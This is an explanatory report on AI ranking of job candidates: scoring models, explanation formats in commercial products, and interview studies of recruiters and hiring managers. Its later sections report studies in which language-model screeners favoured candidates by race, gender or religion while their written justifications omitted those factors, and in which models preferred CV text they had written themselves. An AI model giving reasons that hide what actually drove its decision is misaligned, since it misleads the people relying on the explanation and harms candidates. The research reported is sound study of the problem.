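# How recruiters and hiring managers use explanations of AI candidate rankings

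## What is an AI candidate ranking, and what does an explanation of it look like?

An AI candidate ranking is a list of people ordered by a model's score for how well each fits a vacancy. Agencies, job sites and employers use these lists to decide whose CV to open first, either because a vacancy has drawn more applicants than anyone has time to read, or because the right person may be in a database but has not applied. Much of the software also gives reasons for a candidate's place, in forms such as a short paragraph, a bar chart, a row of stars, or a checklist of requirements met and missed. Any such reason counts as an explanation, even if it is a poor one.

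Recruiters and hiring managers both work with these lists. Recruiters find and screen candidates, either at an agency or on the employer's own staff. Hiring managers, whom some researchers call company representatives, work for the employer and choose whom to hire. Makers of hiring software mostly present their scores as advice and leave the decision to these people, so the effect of a ranking depends a good deal on how they use it and the reasons given for it.

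### From vacancy to shortlist

Take an invented example. A transport company in Rotterdam needs a payroll administrator. It requires two years of payroll work and good Excel, and it would like experience in transport and a payroll diploma. Three people might do, all of them good with Excel:

- Noor has spent three years as an HR assistant at a bakery chain, where she ran the monthly payroll. She wants to do payroll full time.
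- Daan is a bookkeeper who has just finished a payroll diploma but has never run a payroll. He lives around the corner from the depot.
- Eva has the diploma and eight years of payroll at a bus company. She lives ninety minutes away and would rather lead a team.

If the company goes to an agency, an agency recruiter acts first. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes this work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. The recruiter picks a job from a queue and first sees a slate of recommended candidates, which they can go through or skip. Either way, they then search manually through a database of more than 180,000 CVs, using keywords and filters. They shortlist people along the way and usually contact the whole list at the end. In logs from April 2023 to July 2025, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job on average and contacted about 23 people.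 Jobindex learns whether those people liked the job, but not whom the company hired.

An in-house recruiter more often starts from people who have already applied. In Talent Matching, a tool from the recruiting-software firm Greenhouse, the hiring team must first set a "calibration", a list of skills and other criteria with a weight for each. The tool then shows match categories next to the applicants' names during application review, the first stage of the process. The recruiter advances some applicants and rejects others, and the hiring manager typically interviews those who remain and chooses among them. Some hiring managers see the model's output directly. Oracle's undated help page *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions*, for example, addresses both recruiters and hiring managers.

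The two routes call for somewhat different scores. When an agency finds Eva in a database, nobody knows whether she would want the job, so a useful score has to include a guess about that. Once she has applied, she has largely shown that she wants it.

### How a model scores a match

Jobindex uses a cross-encoder, a language model that takes the job posting and the CV together as one input and returns a single score. This lets the model relate any phrase in one text to any phrase in the other. For example, "ran the monthly payroll" in Noor's CV can count towards "payroll experience" in the posting, even though her job title was HR assistant. The CVs with the highest scores make up the slate. According to Kaya and Bogers, Jobindex trained the model on the reactions of candidates whom its recruiters had contacted. A high score therefore means roughly that people with similar CVs have welcomed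 similar jobs, and it doesn't directly measure whether the company would hire the candidate. The model also doesn't produce a list of reasons as it calculates the score, so explaining the score takes a further step.

Other systems process the CV and the job description separately. *AI-powered talent matching*, by engineers at the hiring-software company Eightfold, describes one that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system also measures overlap of skills, closeness of job titles and similarity of past employers, and predicts which kind of company the candidate will join next. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines all this into a score from 0 to 5.

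A graph model starts from relations between things rather than from whole texts. The best-documented examples for this subject come from Maastricht University. *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) puts candidates, vacancies, skills, job types and education levels into one graph, with a labelled link for each relation, such as a candidate having a skill or a vacancy belonging to a job type. For each pair of candidate and vacancy, the system takes random walks through the graph and keeps the paths it finds, up to seven steps long. A neural network then gives each point and link a weight and computes two scores, one for how well the job suits the candidate and one for how well the candidate suits the job. The system later uses those weights to produce explanations.

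The final score is the harmonic mean of the two sides. For Noor, with a candidate-side score of 0.8 and an employer-side score of 0.6, that gives

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 + 0.6} = \frac{0.96}{1.4} \approx 0.69$$

Invented scores for all three candidates show what this choice does to the order:

| Candidate | Candidate side | Employer side | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
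| Noor | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Daan | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 2 |
| Eva | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 3 |

A plain average would tie Noor with Daan. The harmonic mean pulls the result towards the lower of the two scores. Schellingerhout and colleagues chose it because a badly under-qualified candidate is unlikely to be a match, however keen they are. (OKRA itself scores each side from −100 to 100. The example uses 0 to 1 because the harmonic mean only behaves this way for positive numbers.) The harmonic mean also puts Eva last, although she has by far the best employer-side score, so a hiring manager who read the list as a ranking by qualification would be badly misled.

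Large language models allow a fourth approach, scoring against a rubric. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which assigns the model the role of hiring evaluator, sets criteria such as skill match and relevance of experience, supplies the CV and job description, and asks for a numeric score. Rubrics can be much more specific. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of such evaluators, used GPT-5.6 to sort each job description into required and preferred qualifications. For a backend software engineer, the requirements were backend experience, REST APIs, SQL and automated testing. The study then ran 210 CVs through four open-weight models, 20 times per CV, because a model's answer to the same CV can vary even at the setting meant to make its output least random.

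A rubric built from the transport company's wishes would put Eva first, since she meets all four and the rubric leaves out what she wants. Noor and Daan meet two each: Noor has the payroll experience and Excel, and Daan has Excel and the diploma. Their order depends on the product. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review* describes a column that recruiters can sort by the percentage of criteria met, where they would tie at 50%. Workday's (2026) grading rules for its HiredScore tool put basic qualifications first. Noor meets both of these, payroll experience and Excel, and would get an A or a B, while Daan lacks the payroll experience and would get a C or a D.

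### Five ways to explain Noor's first place

Suppose the agency uses the graph model, which ranks Noor first with a score of 0.69. The recruiter might see any of five kinds of explanation for this ranking, and they are not interchangeable.

A short text could read: "Noor ran a monthly payroll for three years and works well with Excel. She is looking for payroll work. She has no experience in transport." A recruiter can read this quickly and repeat it on the phone. It does not show how much each fact counted, or whether these facts are the ones that moved the score. They may not be, because the text may have been written by a different model from the one that produced the score. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) showed texts, bar charts and graphs to two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives.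 ChatGPT had written the texts by summarizing the graph explanation of another model's weights.

A feature attribution shows how much each item contributed to a candidate's score. One common design starts from the score of an average candidate and adds or subtracts an amount for each item. Noor's employer-side score might start at 0.30, gain 0.25 for payroll work and 0.10 for Excel, and lose 0.05 for the lack of transport experience, which makes 0.60. The recruiter can see that payroll work counted most, but not what that work consisted of or how the model recognised it. Many charts also don't show whether an item raised or lowered the score. In the 2023 study, each bar's length was the sum of the weights of links in the graph, and Schellingerhout and colleagues note in the OKRA paper that weights of this kind do not separate what helped a candidate from what hurt.

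In a graph explanation, a thick line would run from Noor to "HR assistant", then to "payroll administration" and then to the vacancy, with a second line through "Excel". This is the only one of the five forms that shows the route, including the step most worth checking, where the model went from an HR job to payroll skills. A full graph is cluttered with faint paths through other people and other vacancies, so Schellingerhout and colleagues also had a simplified version. Neither version shows why Daan and Eva ranked lower.

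A counterfactual explanation, such as "Without the payroll duties in her last job, Noor's employer-side score would be 0.35 and she would be second", identifies the fact on which her place depends. Her combined score would fall to 0.49, below Daan's 0.61. A counterfactual about Eva may be more useful here. If she turned out to be willing to commute, and her candidate-side score rose from 0.3 to 0.7, her combined score would be 0.79 and she would rank first, so a phone call to ask her could change the order of the list. A counterfactual covers only the facts it varies, so a recruiter who reads about Eva's commute learns nothing about the rest of her score. The software's designers also decide which of the many possible changes to show.

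The last form, general ranking criteria, is the same for every candidate: "This list combines fit with the vacancy and likely interest in the job, using job titles, experience, skills and travel distance." It contains nothing about Noor, but it can still prevent a serious misreading, as Eva's third place shows. Listing what a score ignores can be as useful as listing what it uses. Workday states in its documentation for a skills-matching score that the calculation does not consider how recently a candidate acquired a skill, how long the candidate used it, or total years of work experience. Under such a score, Eva's eight years of payroll experience would give her no advantage over Noor, who has three.

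### What current products show

The makers' own pages, mostly undated help pages, show what a recruiter can see on the screen, but not whether anyone looks at it.

Checklists are prominent among the newer features. In August 2026 Workday announced a "Fit & Gap" view for HiredScore, open to customers who opt in. A large language model checks each qualification against the CV. The recruiter sees which requirements the candidate meets and which they miss, a plain-language explanation for each, pointers to the relevant parts of the candidate's profile, and the effect on the grade. Ashby marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided, and recruiters can see the model's reasoning with one click. Greenhouse shows how many of the calibrated skills it matched and highlights the matching words in the CV.

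Other products break the score into parts. Oracle gives zero to three stars each for profile, skills, experience and education. SAP's *Introducing Winston Match* describes separate ratings for skills, work experience and education, along with a written summary. The product also shows whether each skill came from the CV, the job ad or an inference by the software, which may infer from the job title alone that a graphic designer knows Photoshop. At Eightfold, a reviewer can hover over a candidate to see a breakdown of the score. The company's examples of what the breakdown contains are the relevance of the candidate's skills, past work and job titles. These examples don't include the prediction about the candidate's next employer, which Eightfold's engineers call a core feature of the score.

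Written summaries are the third common type. Indeed includes one with its 0–100 "Smart Fit Score", covering strengths and possible gaps. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant names relevant skills and competencies when it surfaces candidates, according to HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year* (2025). Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (December 2025) describes a letter grade that opens into a "report card" on how the software reached it. The company hides the grades of candidates who live in New York City to comply with local law. Not every score comes with reasons. Bullhorn, which makes software for staffing agencies, explains in general terms that its relevancy score draws on past hiring outcomes, but describes no reasons for an individual candidate's score.

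None of these pages describes a graph or a true counterfactual, although Workday's list of missed requirements and their effect on the grade comes close to a counterfactual. Research on graph explanations is therefore research on prototypes, and its results may not apply to the checklists and summaries that most recruiters would see at work.

Explaining a candidate's score also may not explain their place in the list. Greenhouse groups applicants into categories such as "strong match" and "good match", and orders each group by application date. SAP sorts candidates within a category by their exact underlying scores. If Noor and Daan were both "good matches", Noor could rank above Daan in Greenhouse because of when she applied, and in SAP because of a small difference in score. The breakdown of matched skills wouldn't explain either ordering.

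### Verification, justification and neglect

Verification means checking an explanation's claims against the CV, the vacancy or another source. The agency recruiter who reads that Noor ran a payroll and opens her CV to find the line is verifying that claim. Indeed quotes a recruitment coordinator at a senior-living company who used to spend five to seven minutes on every CV and now begins with a quick scan of the summary. The coordinator is using an explanation, but scanning it doesn't verify its claims. Oracle, by contrast, tells its users to keep reading the CVs of suggested candidates before they take the next step.

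Justification means using an explanation to defend a choice to someone else, such as a supervisor, client, candidate or regulator. The recruiter who pastes the three sentences about Noor into an email to the transport company is using them as justification, whether or not the recruiter has verified them. Greenhouse's software supports this use by letting employers export a record of a candidate's match category and the reasoning behind it, for answering candidates' requests and for internal audits.

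Neglect means deciding without using the explanation, and it covers three behaviours. A recruiter may skip the recommendations and search manually, as Jobindex allows on every job. A recruiter may also read the recommendations and then decide on their own view of the candidates. This can be sensible. Workday's *Concept* page on HiredScore grades, last updated in 2023, gives an example in which a recruiter reviews the A and B candidates for an engineering job and then prefers a C candidate whose experience is shorter but more relevant. Finally, a recruiter may accept the ranking without reading the reasons, and contact Noor because she is at the top.

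These three should be counted separately because they have opposite consequences when the ranking is wrong. A bad ranking does little harm to a recruiter who skipped it or who trusted their own reading of the CVs, but a recruiter who accepted it unread acts on its errors. The three also differ in how easily a researcher can observe them. Jobindex's logs separate the jobs on which recruiters checked the recommendations from those on which they skipped them. But a recruiter who studied the case for Noor and agreed with it can leave the same record as one who never looked at it, because both contacted Noor.

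## What do recruiters and hiring managers ask of an explanation?

Researchers have to ask recruiters what they want from an explanation, because logs don't record it. The most direct attempt is the 2023 co-design study, in which Schellingerhout and colleagues asked recruiters, hiring managers and candidates to judge three explanation formats and suggest changes to each. Both recruiters preferred the text, and both hiring managers preferred a simplified graph. Nobody wanted the bar chart on its own. Because each group had only two people, the reasons they gave are more informative than the tally.

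### What the six people saw

The researchers found the participants through personal connections, with the help of the Dutch branch of the recruitment agency Randstad. The participants were four women and two men, aged 23 to 53, from fields including finance, healthcare and marketing. Their knowledge of AI ranged from none to a bachelor's degree in a related field. Each interview took about an hour.

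The explanations came from a model the researchers had trained on data from the Chinese job site Zhaopin, with the text machine-translated from Mandarin. Both the data and the explanations identified people and jobs by number. In one example, ChatGPT's text recommended user 4119 for job 147542 because the user had a strong link to "administrative commissioner", which led to "assistant", then "secretary", then the job. The text took three paragraphs to explain this and repeated most of it at the end. The graph showed the same links as lines, and the bar chart included bars for other vacancies and candidates.

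### Recruiters wanted the deal-breakers first

Both recruiters understood the main message of the text immediately but found it repetitive. They wanted it to open with anything that could rule a candidate out, such as commuting time or a missing minimum requirement. One said that if a candidate didn't meet those basic conditions, there would be no need to see the prediction at all. For the payroll job in Rotterdam, Eva's ninety-minute commute would then come before her eight years of experience.

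This request is sensible, but much of what the recruiters wanted was a good briefing on the match rather than an explanation of the ranking. If the model never used travel time, a recruiter who reads about Eva's commute learns something about Eva but not why she ranked third. The recruiters had little reason to care about the difference, since they usually considered the details of how the model reached its prediction irrelevant. A well-written summary could therefore give them the briefing they wanted without reflecting how the model ranked the candidate, and they might never notice.

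The two recruiters disagreed about how long an explanation should be. One liked a longer text because it gave them more to talk about on the phone when persuading a candidate or a client. The other thought three paragraphs of three sentences would be enough. A shorter text makes it quicker to compare several matches, and the recruiter can then think of further arguments for the best one. These preferences suit different parts of the same job, so Schellingerhout and colleagues recommend a short text by default, with a longer one available. The longer text would still need some structure, and one suggestion was a paragraph each on skills, experience and interests.

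The recruiters could read the graph but saw little use for it. "I understand it, but it means little to me," said one, who added that having to use it for every vacancy or candidate would be a problem. They would use it occasionally, for example when the text was complicated or when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. The full graph, with all its minor links, would be useful only if someone asked whether a particular skill or past job had counted.

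### Hiring managers preferred a simplified graph

The hiring managers had more trouble with the text. One read it four times before working out how the model had linked the vacancy to the candidate. They quickly found the same link in the simplified graph, and one said the line at the bottom was all that was needed. They strongly disliked the full graph, which one thought "should be banned".

The researchers had expected graphs to suit people who already knew about AI, but this was wrong for these six participants. A candidate who knew a lot about AI preferred text, while the two hiring managers, who came to prefer the graph, had no strong background in AI. The researchers suggest that practice with charts matters more. Looking back on the interviews in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, Schellingerhout (2024) adds that the hiring managers also leaned towards text at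 first, and preferred the graph only after spending some time learning to read it. A hiring manager who fills two vacancies a year might never get enough practice to find the graph easier than text.

The difference between the groups may also be due to the texts they read. The hiring managers read a company-side text, which was more abstract and had many steps between vacancy and candidate, so they may have disliked that particular text rather than text in general. The study can't separate the two explanations because the groups did not read the same texts.

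The graph also left some participants with unanswered questions. One hiring manager would have picked a different candidate from the one recommended, because that candidate "seems closer to the vacancy". One of the job candidates was similarly puzzled that the path ran through other relevant vacancies which the system had not recommended. Both were asking for a comparison with the alternatives, which none of the three formats provided.

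### The bar chart failed, but it was a poor bar chart

All three groups rejected the bar chart as a sole explanation. Its bars referred to vacancies and people the participants had never heard of, so it was probably unusable. Several participants described a chart they would find useful. One candidate wanted bars for personal skills, showing, for example, that experience with Excel had counted and the ability to drive a truck had not. The hiring managers thought a chart with proper job titles could help them confirm that the model had ignored irrelevant details. They also liked the idea of one bar for each type of information, to show them which parts of the text deserved attention. One manager had been trying to estimate those values while reading.

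The recruiters instead wanted the chart to become a list of the top ten possible matches, sorted by score, which would rank the matches without explaining them.

So the study is good evidence against bar charts labeled with database numbers, but weak evidence against feature attribution in general. Oracle's separate star ratings for skills, experience and education are closer to what the participants asked for than the chart they saw.

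### Why the researchers added "put it in your own words"

Part of the study's purpose was to test an interview guide that other researchers could reuse. It has five parts, and the interviews led to three changes:

| What the interviewer wants to find out | Main questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | Which information counted most, and which least? | New question: how would you put the explanation into your own words? |
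| Transparency | Does the explanation help you understand why the system made this recommendation? | A follow-up about improving understanding now asks what information is missing |
| Usefulness | Does it make sense, and does it help you decide? | New question: how could you see yourself using it in your daily work? |
| Trust | Is the prediction reliable? Would you trust it if it were about you? | None |
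| Preference | What would you add, and what is redundant? | None |

The own-words question, which asks recruiters to restate the argument, fills a gap in the original guide. Participants were often quick to name the most and least important items in an explanation, but some who saw that the job types mattered could not connect them into a single argument. With Noor's graph, a recruiter could correctly answer that "HR assistant" and "payroll administration" counted most by finding the thickest line, without realising that the model had inferred payroll skills from a type of HR job. That step is harder to leave out when restating the argument.

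This also matters for the preferences, because a person can like an explanation and misunderstand it. Schellingerhout and colleagues knew of earlier research in which people's preferences did not match their understanding. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), an experiment with 410 HR managers in Germany, measured preference and understanding separately.

The question about daily work came from a different problem. Some participants agreed that an explanation was sensible or could help with a decision, but said they would personally stick to another format or do the work by hand. Without that question, an interviewer could easily record them as satisfied users.

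### Some needs concern the whole list

The needs described so far concern one match at a time, but interviews at Jobindex, the Danish agency, also revealed needs that concern the whole list. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports interviews with 10 recruiters, 16 other agency employees, 9 job seekers and representatives of 5 companies, each lasting 30 to 45 minutes. The interviews were about fairness and didn't test any explanations. The interviewers asked people to imagine a list of 20 recommended candidates and say what they would need to know to judge whether it was fair. Many of the answers describe information that an explanation could supply.

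Nearly everyone began with qualifications. Most wanted to settle them before looking at anything else, just as the 2023 recruiters wanted to see minimum requirements first. There was less agreement on what counts as a qualification. One sales employee at the agency wanted to include personality traits, and another cultural fit. A checklist that marks Noor as "qualified" could therefore mean something different to the recruiter who sends it and the client who reads it.

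A common request was to compare the shortlist with the pool of available candidates. One recruiter said that a list with 18 women out of 20 would be a problem if half of the pool were men. No explanation of an individual score could reveal this mismatch, because the recruiter would also need figures for the pool.

An HR manager at the agency pointed out that candidates on page two of the list might be just as qualified as those on page one, but would not get the offer. One recruiter admitted to losing concentration around the twentieth CV. Recruiters who lose focus partway down the list need to know whether the gap between the twentieth and fortieth candidates is large or trivial.

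Some of the people Kaya and Bogers interviewed thought they needed no explanation. When asked to imagine searching for an IT manager and finding only men near the top, two recruiters assumed that the order depended only on their own search criteria, and a product manager assumed that the men were better qualified. The recruiters' assumption would be wrong for recommended candidates, because Jobindex's model scores CVs against the job posting before the recruiter searches. A short statement of the ranking criteria would correct it. But people who believe they already know how a list works are unlikely to ask for one, so a study of stated preferences will tend to miss this need.

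Three of the job seekers mentioned feedback from companies as part of fair treatment, which hiring professionals would have to provide. One of the three described this as a decent rejection with reasons. Participants in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), a study of job seekers, similarly wanted to know the reasons behind a matching score. An explanation that satisfies a recruiter may be of little help in answering job seekers, particularly if it covers only shortlisted candidates.

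These interviews are limited because Kaya works at Jobindex, team leaders there chose which recruiters to interview, and the participants mostly knew one agency in one country. The findings are best read as evidence that some recruiters have these needs, with little indication of how common the needs are among recruiters elsewhere.

### How certain is the ranking?

Recruiters and hiring managers may also need to know how much confidence to place in a ranking. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype designed to show this. It repeatedly hides random parts of a candidate's information, rescores the candidate each time, and calculates how likely the candidate is to rank in each place. Noor, for example, might rank first in half of the runs and third in a fifth. The screen orders candidates by their average place and lists those with the most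 uncertain places in a second table.

The uncertainty was large. For a payroll implementation specialist, the original ranking and the new one had a similarity of 0.25, meaning that the two lists of 50 people shared only about 20 names. In tests on several real job descriptions, the researchers found most candidates practically indistinguishable. A fluent explanation of why someone ranked 12th in such a list would be rather misleading.

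The researchers showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers at a half-day workshop. The participants liked the general idea, but one warned that a separate table of uncertain cases could make the candidates look doubtful, when the doubt was about the model. They also described judging CVs by clues that software would probably miss, such as a focus on measurable outcomes, which they took as a sign of structured thinking. They said recruiters work under time pressure and can't review many candidates in detail, which is a difficulty for a design that gives them more information to take in. The published account is brief and does not separate the recruiters' views from those of the policy makers.

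### How far to trust the stated preferences

Two interviews can show that a need exists, the reason for it, and disagreements such as the one over the length of the text, but not how common a preference is. If only half of all recruiters preferred text, two picked at random would still both prefer it a quarter of the time. The participants in the 2023 study also weren't picked at random, since the researchers found them through people they knew.

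The model was also weak, scoring 0.26 on a standard measure of how well a system orders its top ten results, where 1 is perfect. Schellingerhout and colleagues were not trying to build a strong model, and they hand-picked examples that looked sensible and did not require knowledge of a particular industry. This was a reasonable way to keep bad recommendations from spoiling a comparison of formats. But participants never saw the model's usual range of explanations, including the foolish ones, so their comments on trust are hard to apply to real use.

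ChatGPT wrote the texts in early 2023, and a current model could easily avoid the repetition and the database numbers, so the complaints about wording are out of date. Recruiters' wish to see deal-breakers first and to have something to say on the phone comes from their job, and seems much more likely to last.

The closest thing to a replication is a later experiment by the same research team, which tested a prototype on 30 people, ten from each user group (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024). According to Schellingerhout, recruiters again strongly favoured text, but hiring managers were more divided. These results strengthen the 2023 case for giving recruiters text and weaken the one for giving hiring managers graphs.

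Other interview studies mostly address this question indirectly. *AI no matter what?*, based on 15 interviews, found transparency central to recruiters' attitudes towards AI in selection. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) used interviews with two recruiters and a developer to map how one agency works, and found that the recruiter reviews the AI's list to make sure the results are valid. Neither finding shows which form of explanation a recruiter needs for that review.

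Even a well-replicated preference might not predict what people do at work. The 2023 participants had an hour to discuss a few selected examples, whereas a recruiter at Jobindex views about 106 CVs for one job. People in the 2024 experiment had clear favourites among the formats, but replacing the real explanations with random ones made little difference to their opinion of the system.

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. Most said that they were in control of hiring decisions, yet many rarely questioned or verified the software's output. One, whose office uses an AI tool to filter applicants, saw no need to double-check whom it had removed. Another passes AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely go back to the transcripts.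 The recruiters in the 2023 study, by contrast, had insisted that they would always want to check a recommendation against the CV. The two studies interviewed different people using different tools, so the newer one doesn't prove that the 2023 recruiters were wrong about themselves. Its evidence is also self-reported, but recruiters have little reason to exaggerate how seldom they check.

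## How do they check what the system says, and what can they not check?

The recruiters in Schellingerhout and colleagues' 2023 co-design study insisted on checking recommendations against the CV, even when the explanation made sense, and said they would also read the vacancy text. One complained that the explanation contained very little about either and said, "It would be nice to check if it's actually right." As a second check, they wanted to talk to the candidate and the company by phone before accepting a match.

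If an explanation seemed sensible, recruiters would move that CV and vacancy to the top of their list before reading either. This limits which mistakes they can catch by reading. A recruiter who opens Noor's CV first may discover that she never ran a payroll. But if the model has wrongly ranked a good candidate fortieth, the recruiter would have to read down to the fortieth CV to find out, and an explanation of Noor's score gives them no reason to do so.

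The hiring managers were wary of phrases such as "relevant experience". They wanted to look up the experience and judge its relevance themselves, but one pointed out that the explanation didn't allow this. Their caution seems right, because Noor's "relevant experience" might mean three years as an HR assistant, and whether those years are relevant depends on what she did. More detail would help, but Schellingerhout and colleagues note that it would also complicate a text that the managers already had to read several times.

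The other hiring manager was willing to check much less. If the model performed well enough, this manager would use the simplified graph only as a sanity check: "If the model does what it says it does, I would simply trust it." Somebody would still have to measure how well the model performs, because a glance at one graph can't show that.

One of the two managers also said that people already expect a certain outcome and start to question the model only when its prediction doesn't match. This kind of check misses any error that agrees with the manager's expectations. A manager who assumes that bookkeepers make good payroll administrators won't question a list that wrongly puts Daan at the top.

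The managers' idea of using a bar chart to confirm that the model had ignored irrelevant details checks the model rather than the candidate. A long bar for Noor's driving licence would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong. But if no bar looks odd, the manager learns much less, because the chart covers only the items its designers chose to show.

### One sentence, two claims

Suppose the explanation reads, "Noor ranks first because she ran a monthly payroll for three years." It makes a claim about Noor, that she did this work, and a claim about the ranking, that this work is why she came first.

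The recruiter can check the claim about Noor against her CV in a few seconds. This confirms that the software copied the CV correctly, but not that the CV is true. Noor may have exaggerated, and calling the bakery chain or asking her pointed questions about payroll would test that better.

Noor's CV can't show whether the model ranked her first because of her payroll work. To test that, someone would have to remove the payroll work from her CV and score her again. In the counterfactual given earlier, she dropped to second place, so the explanation would hold. If her score didn't change, the explanation would be wrong about the ranking even though it was right about her experience. A recruiter who finds the payroll work in the CV may easily think they have confirmed the whole explanation.

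Researchers outside recruitment draw similar distinctions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes judging an explanation of a model's output against that model's decision logic, and a free-standing explanation against its source evidence. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts a claim about a model as verifiable if there is a method, acceptable to the intended audience, for checking whether it describes the model's behaviour accurately. Rescoring Noor would be such a method for an engineer at the software company, but a recruiter who has only the CV and the vacancy cannot use it.

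An explanation is faithful to the extent that it gives the real causes of a ranking. It can be unfaithful in at least two ways even when every fact it gives about the candidate is correct.

### A thick line may not be a point in the candidate's favour

The 2023 explanations came from a graph attention network. At each point in the graph, this kind of model decides how much information to take in from each neighbouring point. It gives every incoming link a raw score $s_i$, which can be positive or negative, and then converts the raw scores into attention weights:

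$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The exponential is always positive, so every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights at one point add up to 1. Suppose Eva has links to "team leadership", "payroll" and "payroll diploma", with raw scores of 1, 0 and −1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so even the link with the negative raw score gets a positive weight.

A weight measures how much information passes along a link. Later stages of the model determine whether that information raises or lowers the match score. In the 2023 system, those stages were a second attention layer and an ordinary neural-network layer, with separate versions for the candidate's side and the company's side. Eva wants to lead a team, and the payroll job has no team to lead, so the information from "team leadership" could well lower her candidate-side score. The graph would still show it as her thickest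 line, and a hiring manager would probably read it as the best argument for her. The bar chart can't show negative effects either, because its bars are sums of these weights, which are all positive.

The text version, ChatGPT's summary of the graph, made the problem worse. In the published example, it described one link as very important for explaining why the user "would be a good match". The weights could support calling the link important, but they didn't show whether it counted for or against the candidate. ChatGPT added the claim that it counted in the candidate's favor.

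### Language models leave out what moved the decision

Many newer tools use the same language model to judge the CV and to write the reasons. This removes the handover between two systems, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons reflect how the model judged the CV. A model that writes its reasons after giving a score can produce any plausible justification for that score. Asking for the reasons first seems safer, because they are then part of the model's input when it decides. Several recent studies tested whether those reasons include the factors that affected the decision.

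Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the signals of race and gender, such as the name, and told the models not to discriminate. Without realistic context, the models treated the versions almost identically. The researchers then added details such as a company's name and its description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

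The researchers checked the justifications from three commercial models for mentions of race or gender, in conditions where the decisions showed a significant bias. They found none, either through keyword searches or through a review by GPT-4o. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model that reasons before it answers, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. None of its reasoning referred to the signal.

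To test whether something other than race and gender had caused the difference, the researchers neutralized the patterns in open models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender. The gaps shrank to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, which is good evidence that these patterns were driving the decisions.

A recruiter who checked one of these explanations against the CV would probably find nothing wrong. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion to the application. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but called the ratio an insurmountable concern when rejecting the loan and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when approving the loan. Anyone checking the ratio would have found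 it correct in both explanations.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such influences. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, the software then creates two versions of each application, one with more of it and one with less, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if the factor shifts decisions significantly and the model being tested cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

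Across 1,336 hiring applications, five of the seven models showed a largely unstated preference for women, and five for candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, which the job description didn't require.

The same study suggests that stated reasons can be partly informative. The models openly discussed many factors that affected their decisions, including how near candidates lived and whether they had international experience. How much they disclosed varied a lot by model. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 6%. But Grok's reasoning mostly failed to mention two race-related factors that influenced its hiring decisions.

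The two studies share a collection of CVs, so they aren't fully independent, and Arcuschin and colleagues used only one software engineering job. The automatic edits may sometimes have changed more than the intended factor. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may disclose more or be less biased. The tests also don't cover the graph models and cross-encoders described earlier, which don't write reasons.

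Requiring a model to explain itself doesn't seem to make its decisions fairer either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 artificial CVs from Singapore, with and without asking for a two- or three-sentence explanation before the verdict. The CVs had no names, but most contained languages, hobbies and activities that hinted at ethnicity and gender. When the models scored candidates separately, the gap between the most and least favoured groups was 0.063 without explanations and 0.072 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall pattern was not statistically significant. The favoured groups were Chinese and Caucasian men, so bias doesn't always run in the direction found in the American-style tests.

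Some audits find almost no bias in the scores. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested open-weight models on Australian CVs and found that any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. So a recruiter can't assume that a given product has a hidden demographic influence, but can't rule one out by reading its explanations either.

### The influence of who wrote the CV

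Candidates increasingly use language models to write their CVs, and this may affect how a language model ranks them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then had to choose the stronger of its own summary and the human one.

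The researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing and found that the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Self-preference is the chance that a model chooses its own text minus the chance that it chooses the human's. GPT-4o's 82% corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91 times out of 100. For three of the models, the researchers also asked people to judge which summary was better. All three still tended to choose their own summaries when the human judges preferred the human-written one.

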